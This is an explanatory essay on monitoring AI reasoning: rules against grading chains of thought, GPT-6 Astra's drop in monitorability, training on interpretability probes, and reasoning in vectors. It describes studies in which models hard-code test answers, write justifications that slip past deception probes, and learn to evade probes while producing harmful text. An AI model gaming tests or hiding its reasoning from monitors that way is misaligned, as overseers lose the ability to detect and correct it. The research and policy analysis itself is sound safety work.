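Grading only the answers can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A model penalized for rude answers may also become more polite in its reasoning. This effect is probably stronger when a model does not clearly separate its reasoning from its answers. Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in messages to users, which graders are allowed to read. Anthropic acknowledged that this might make the reasoning more "user-friendly" and less revealing.

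In an appendix to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do. He suspects this is largely because training has in effect shaped the reasoning, through spillover more than through the grading errors. No published measurement supports this guess.

Redwood Research warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one rule, because a model's reasoning could become unreliable even if no grader ever read it. The warning is sound, but compliance with the rule is easier to check than most ways of protecting monitorability. A developer can check in code whether a grader received the reasoning, while nobody yet knows how to measure spillover in a large training run with much precision.

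### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence for Redwood's warning came four months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed a decline in monitorability among the seven most important facts about the safety of the launch.

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a model a task and asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

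OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and tends to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap disappeared, though it persisted in two tests. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor that saw everything generally did worse.

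OpenAI also measures whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning is unlikely to be able to disguise it. In early 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models and found that none followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. It also found that a small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of RL. Astra's score, however, rose during RL. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

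The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that the model also needs written reasoning less. Without a chain of thought, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model escapes monitoring in practice.

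None of this seems to have come from breaking the rule. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, and it had a detection system by then. It is also "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the card, but had found that the greater control coincided with the improved ability to work without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning outside natural language, a separate threat to monitoring that the next section covers.

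Rewarding brevity is one ordinary practice that could shorten a model's reasoning without anyone judging its content. NVIDIA did this with its video model. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it did anything similar when training Astra. The spirit of the rule, as most developers state it, probably allows such a reward, though a strict reader could call it direct pressure on the chain of thought.

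Tomek Korbak, who helped write OpenAI's optimistic post earlier in the year, said after Astra's release that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, as quoted by The Stack, and that monitoring of reasoning currently has no good substitute. OpenAI was more confident. In its tests, Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did, and it regards a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra one. But developers learn how a model behaves partly by reading its reasoning, so the two protections are less independent than OpenAI's view implies.

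OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The promise would apply whichever training technique caused the decline, so it could cover fine-tuning, spillover and rewards for brevity as well as grading. However, the system card did not specify the limit, and OpenAI left itself free to replace readable reasoning with other kinds of monitoring.

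### Step 3 under the rule

If the invented developer had adopted OpenAI's or Anthropic's rule, it could not carry out step 3 as planned. Under the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation, it could go ahead if it had a good enough reason. With no policy of its own, it would be free to start, but if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to tell the AI Office if the training made the model's reasoning less legible.

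The mild results of the accidents give little reassurance to a developer planning to do this on purpose. Step 3 would expose the reasoning in every episode, about 12 times the share in Mythos Preview and 67 times the share in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's best evidence was also that the reasoning barely affected its graders' scores, whereas it would strongly affect the scores of a grader designed to evaluate it.

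The developer could get much of the same benefit without grading the reasoning. Anthropic uses monitors to search training episodes for cheating but does not use their findings as rewards. When a monitor finds a problem, engineers look for the cause, such as a faulty test that a model can pass without doing the work, and repair it. For subtler problems, they build a simple test that recreates the behaviour, then train on data from a different source. In one check, a key part of this monitoring detected about 90% of a set of realistic examples of cheating. This approach takes more work than adding the reasoning to the grader's input. Anthropic also warns that engineers who repeatedly adjust training until an evaluation improves can spoil that evaluation almost as surely as if they had trained on it.

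The rule seems to change what developers do. At both companies, reward code unintentionally ended up reading the reasoning, so keeping the two apart takes deliberate work, and OpenAI built a detection system to help. Nobody outside the companies knows how much performance they give up by following the rule. It is easy to keep if the loss is small, but a developer that found that grading the reasoning made its models much better at long tasks could drop the rule without asking anyone. Its customers might not notice, because they seldom see the raw reasoning.

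## Training on a model's internal signals, and reasoning that cannot be read

The rule against grading written reasoning is part of a broader principle, under which developers also should not use readings of a model's internal activations as rewards. No law contains this principle, and even people who worry about the same dangers disagree about how strictly to apply it.

### The principle and who holds it

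In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model on the tools used to inspect it, including probes and monitors that read its chain of thought, "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers who train on such a tool will be unable to rely on it when they most need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expressed the idea in 2022, before it had this name: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both men in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about large language models.

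Among frontier developers, Anthropic comes closest to following the principle, because its own rule covers activations as well as written reasoning, with some exceptions. OpenAI's rule covers only the chain of thought.

### How a probe can supply a reward

A simple probe computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the network, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. RL can use this probability like any other score.

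Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, and all of them pass the tests. Four are honest solutions and twelve are cheats, ten of which a deception probe catches. If the developer awards 1 for passing and subtracts 1 when the probe fires, the average score is 0.375. Under GRPO, each honest solution counts as +0.625 relative to that average, and so does each of the two cheats that the probe missed. If the task is so hard that all 16 attempts cheat, and the probe again misses two, the average is 0.125 and training reinforces only the two undetected cheats, at +0.875 each. The outcome depends partly on how often the model finds an honest way to succeed.

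### Goodfire's experiment with hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train a model to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false claims as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Checking every claim with a web search would be too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, but a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states it confidently.

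The team started with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The team then trained four probes to predict labels of this kind from Gemma's activations:

- A localisation probe finds the words that make up a checkable claim.
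- A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- A retraction probe estimates whether the model has properly withdrawn a false claim.
- A correction probe estimates whether the model has replaced it with a true one.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. The retraction or correction probe scores the result, and the original Gemma judges whether the text is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of the three scores, so a correction that scores well on the probe but makes no sense gets almost no reward.

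The probes that supply the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. Because the copy never changes, the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing how it represents a false claim internally.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but the retrained model alone produced only 10% fewer. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made its later claims more accurate, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. Untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, produced roughly 30% fewer hallucinations, which means that much of the improvement did not depend on using a probe as a reward. The method's rewards for the first 300 training steps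 cost about $3,800 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

Prasad and colleagues checked for several ways the model could have earned its rewards without becoming more accurate. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, though it fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemini preferred the new model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the evaluation may have missed errors that Gemini tends to make. The team audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

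The probes still worked after training, which is the most relevant finding for the dispute. On the new model's own activations, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. But the team had never used those two probes as rewards, so this was a fairly easy test. The test was harder for the retraction and correction probes, because training had optimised against them. They picked the best of 32 corrections as well from the new model's activations as from the frozen copy's. This result comes from a single training run. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, calls the evidence "only a first data point", and the paper acknowledges that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

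### Preventative steering

Developers can also use a model's internals in training without rewarding the model for a probe's reading. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes work in Anthropic's fellowship programme on one such method. The method uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Researchers find the vector by taking the difference between the model's average activations over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't.

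During fine-tuning, the training software adds a fixed multiple of this vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if the training data contains a lot of flattery, the vector already pushes the model to flatter, so the weights do not have to change to reproduce it. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model should then flatter less than if it had learned from the same data without the vector. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, as quoted in The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that the method preserves a model's general abilities better than suppressing the trait after training.

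A strict reading of Mowshowitz's rule would probably forbid preventative steering too, since it uses an inspection tool in training. But his argument for the rule applies less directly, because preventative steering does not score attempts and so does not reward the model for hiding a trait from a probe. The method can still fail if the model learns the same trait from the data in a form that the vector does not capture. Developers also use persona vectors to monitor models, so a careful developer would check that the vector still detects the trait after training.

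### The case for a strict rule

Strict supporters of the rule argue that a developer can never inspect everything inside a model. If training penalises the faults that a tool can detect, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones it can't. A low reading from the probe would then be poor evidence that the model was honest.

They made this objection to Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), which sets out a broader plan than RLFR. Goodfire wants to split each training update into components that people can understand and apply only the useful ones. In its example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate slang and learns both. Deleting the slang component from the update does not work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates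 how each weight should change). A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* answered that the pressure would move to parts of the model that people don't understand.

A separate worry is that developers who train on interpretability tools lose them as a test set, an independent check kept out of training. For example, a developer that trained on its best lie detector could no longer use it to find out whether the model lies.

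### Replies and conditional versions

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* questions why developers may train on behaviour but not on internals, since all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, which could show whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. A commenter pointed out that the reward models developers have long used are often close to probes on a model's last layer, which is a good reason not to treat every use of activations as forbidden. But these reward models usually use activations from a separate network, so they are more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model being trained.

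Other defenders rely on the structure of the training method. Byrnes argues that the human brain uses something like a probe as a reward, since just believing that a friend is suffering feels bad. In his account, this works because the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing what they believe, so it does not corrupt the beliefs it depends on. He thinks AI systems built in a similar way deserve study. A language model does not separate beliefs from desires in this way. Byrnes later added that even his preferred design could reinforce a deceptive plan that happened to escape detection.

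To address the test-set worry, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes, while a test before release can use slower ones that need more. One candidate for testing is the natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* (May 2026). They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions that a developer never trained on could help show whether a probe had stopped working. They are an imperfect check, because the autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Goodfire also admits that tools with shared assumptions may fail together, and that all its proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

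These replies suggest a conditional rule that a developer may train on some measures of a model's behaviour or internals if it keeps others in reserve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, favours a strict form, with no training on anything remotely similar to the reserved measures. A looser proposal allows training on interpretability tools only in the last stage, so that later RL can't build on faults the tools missed. That would limit the damage, but the example with 16 attempts shows that even one stage can reinforce undetected cheating.

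The conditional rule is better because it protects what the original was meant to and still lets developers use methods that might make models safer. But it is harder to enforce. An auditor can check whether a probe's reading was used in the reward, but there is no standard way to measure whether two tools are different enough.

### What the tests show so far

To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also has a probe in its reward. They would then compare how often each copy misbehaves, using evidence that does not depend on the probe, and whether new probes and other tools still detect the misbehaviour. If the probe-trained copy behaved better and remained as easy to inspect, a strict rule against such training would be hard to defend. *The future of aligning deep learning systems*, a post from March 2026, makes the related point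 that some techniques may remove many faults relative to the interpretability lost.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar design in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They trained four models to write code in an environment where a model could see the test and get the highest reward by hard-coding the expected answer. With a weak penalty from a deception probe, some models kept cheating but wrote justifications that did not trigger the probe. With a strong penalty, plus another for differing greatly from the original model, the models became honest and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

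The same study found that ordinary RL can make a probe unreliable even when the model is not trained against it. Without any probe penalty, general deception probes fell from almost perfect accuracy to about chance, apparently because the models came to treat hard-coding as acceptable. Adding the penalty did not make this worse, and a new probe trained on this task could still detect the cheating perfectly. Developers who keep probes out of the reward therefore still have to retest them after any long RL run.

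*RL-Obfuscation*, by Gupta and Jenner, shows the danger more clearly. They trained models to produce harmful text that a probe did not detect by rewarding them when they succeeded. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and retrained models processed identical text, so the training had changed the models' activations as well as their words. The models easily evaded probes that scored each token separately, but had more difficulty evading probes that used the whole passage.

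These results are compatible, because Gupta and Jenner left their models no honest way to earn the reward, while Taufeeque and colleagues' models could solve the task properly. RLFR is an even easier case, since a model can always express uncertainty. On present evidence, using a probe as a reward is most dangerous when models can rarely succeed honestly, which may often be true of the long agent tasks that frontier developers care about. No one has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

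### Is anyone likely to do it?

No frontier developer is known to use a probe as a reward for a model it has released. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* predicted that this would not change soon, because altering the complicated software that trains frontier models would be "a massive pain". Commenters disagreed, and in reply to one of them the post's author conceded that adding a probe to the reward would be only "fairly annoying", but expected retraining the probe during the run to be much harder. A commenter answered that the changes would take a few days at most, and that even regular retraining would not be very difficult. The author worries more about retraining than about using a fixed probe, because retraining could teach a model not to form any representation that a probe can read.

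The technical barrier is therefore low and falling. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private test of Silico, a platform for training models, and published a reproduction of RLFR on it. Critics had feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to frontier companies. Goodfire says its solutions would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

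A developer could obey every rule about graders and probes and still lose readable reasoning by changing the model's architecture. At each step of its reasoning, an ordinary model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to choose one token. The next step starts from that token, so much of the information in the vector is not passed on in the text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. Some researchers therefore let the model pass the vector itself to the next step. AI safety researchers often call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

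Hao and colleagues at Meta built a small model of this kind, Coconut, in 2024. They first trained it on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. On a test of logical planning, it scored 97.0% with about 14 reasoning steps, compared with 77.5% and 49 tokens for the same model reasoning in text. But on school mathematics it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% in text. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion weights that runs the same group of layers repeatedly before it writes each token. Its results on reasoning tests kept improving with more repetitions, until it used about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights.

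Practical difficulties have probably limited the use of these designs more than any rule has. Ordinary models process all the tokens of a document in parallel during pretraining, but a model that passes its own vectors from one step to the next has to compute them one after another, which is slower. Developers also have trillions of tokens of human text to train on, but no equivalent collection of vectors.

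No frontier developer has confirmed that it uses such a design. The closest to a known case is GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune reported does part of its reasoning outside natural language, but this could refer to the computation that every large model does before it writes a token. OpenAI said that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That may mean the architecture did change, but it does not show that the model passes vectors from step to step.

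In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that reason in vectors might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. They urged developers to consider monitorability when deciding how to train models and whether to release them. No frontier developer appears to have promised to avoid architectures that reason in vectors altogether. OpenAI's promise to limit any further decline in monitorability could restrict its use of them, and the EU's Code of Practice may require a signatory to report them.

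A ban on reasoning that cannot be read would be difficult to define, because all language models do some of their reasoning internally. A model that runs 20 layers four times does about as much computation between tokens as an ordinary model with 80 layers. If a law prohibited repeating layers, a developer could build the 80-layer model instead. A limit on how much sequential computation a model may do before it writes something readable would cover both designs. But regulators would have to choose the limit, and the model might still write text that reveals little about its reasoning.

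### Step 4 and the developer's choices

No law prevents the invented developer from doing step 4, RL with a probe's reading as the reward. Anthropic's policy would prohibit it unless the company made an exception. A developer without such a policy could start once its engineers connected the probe to the reward.

A developer whose probe detects deception should not be too reassured by Goodfire's results. A model can earn a full reward by retracting a doubtful claim, but it may earn nothing if it stops cheating at a hard task. The developer could lower the risk by running the probe on a frozen copy, keeping the trained model close to the original, and leaving out tasks that the model rarely solves honestly. It should also check the result with other probes and a different kind of inspection tool, none of which were used in training.

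If a developer monitors its models with small internal probes, as OpenAI does, using the same probes as a training reward would weaken that safeguard. If the model also reasoned in vectors, the developer would have no readable chain of thought to check when the probes failed.
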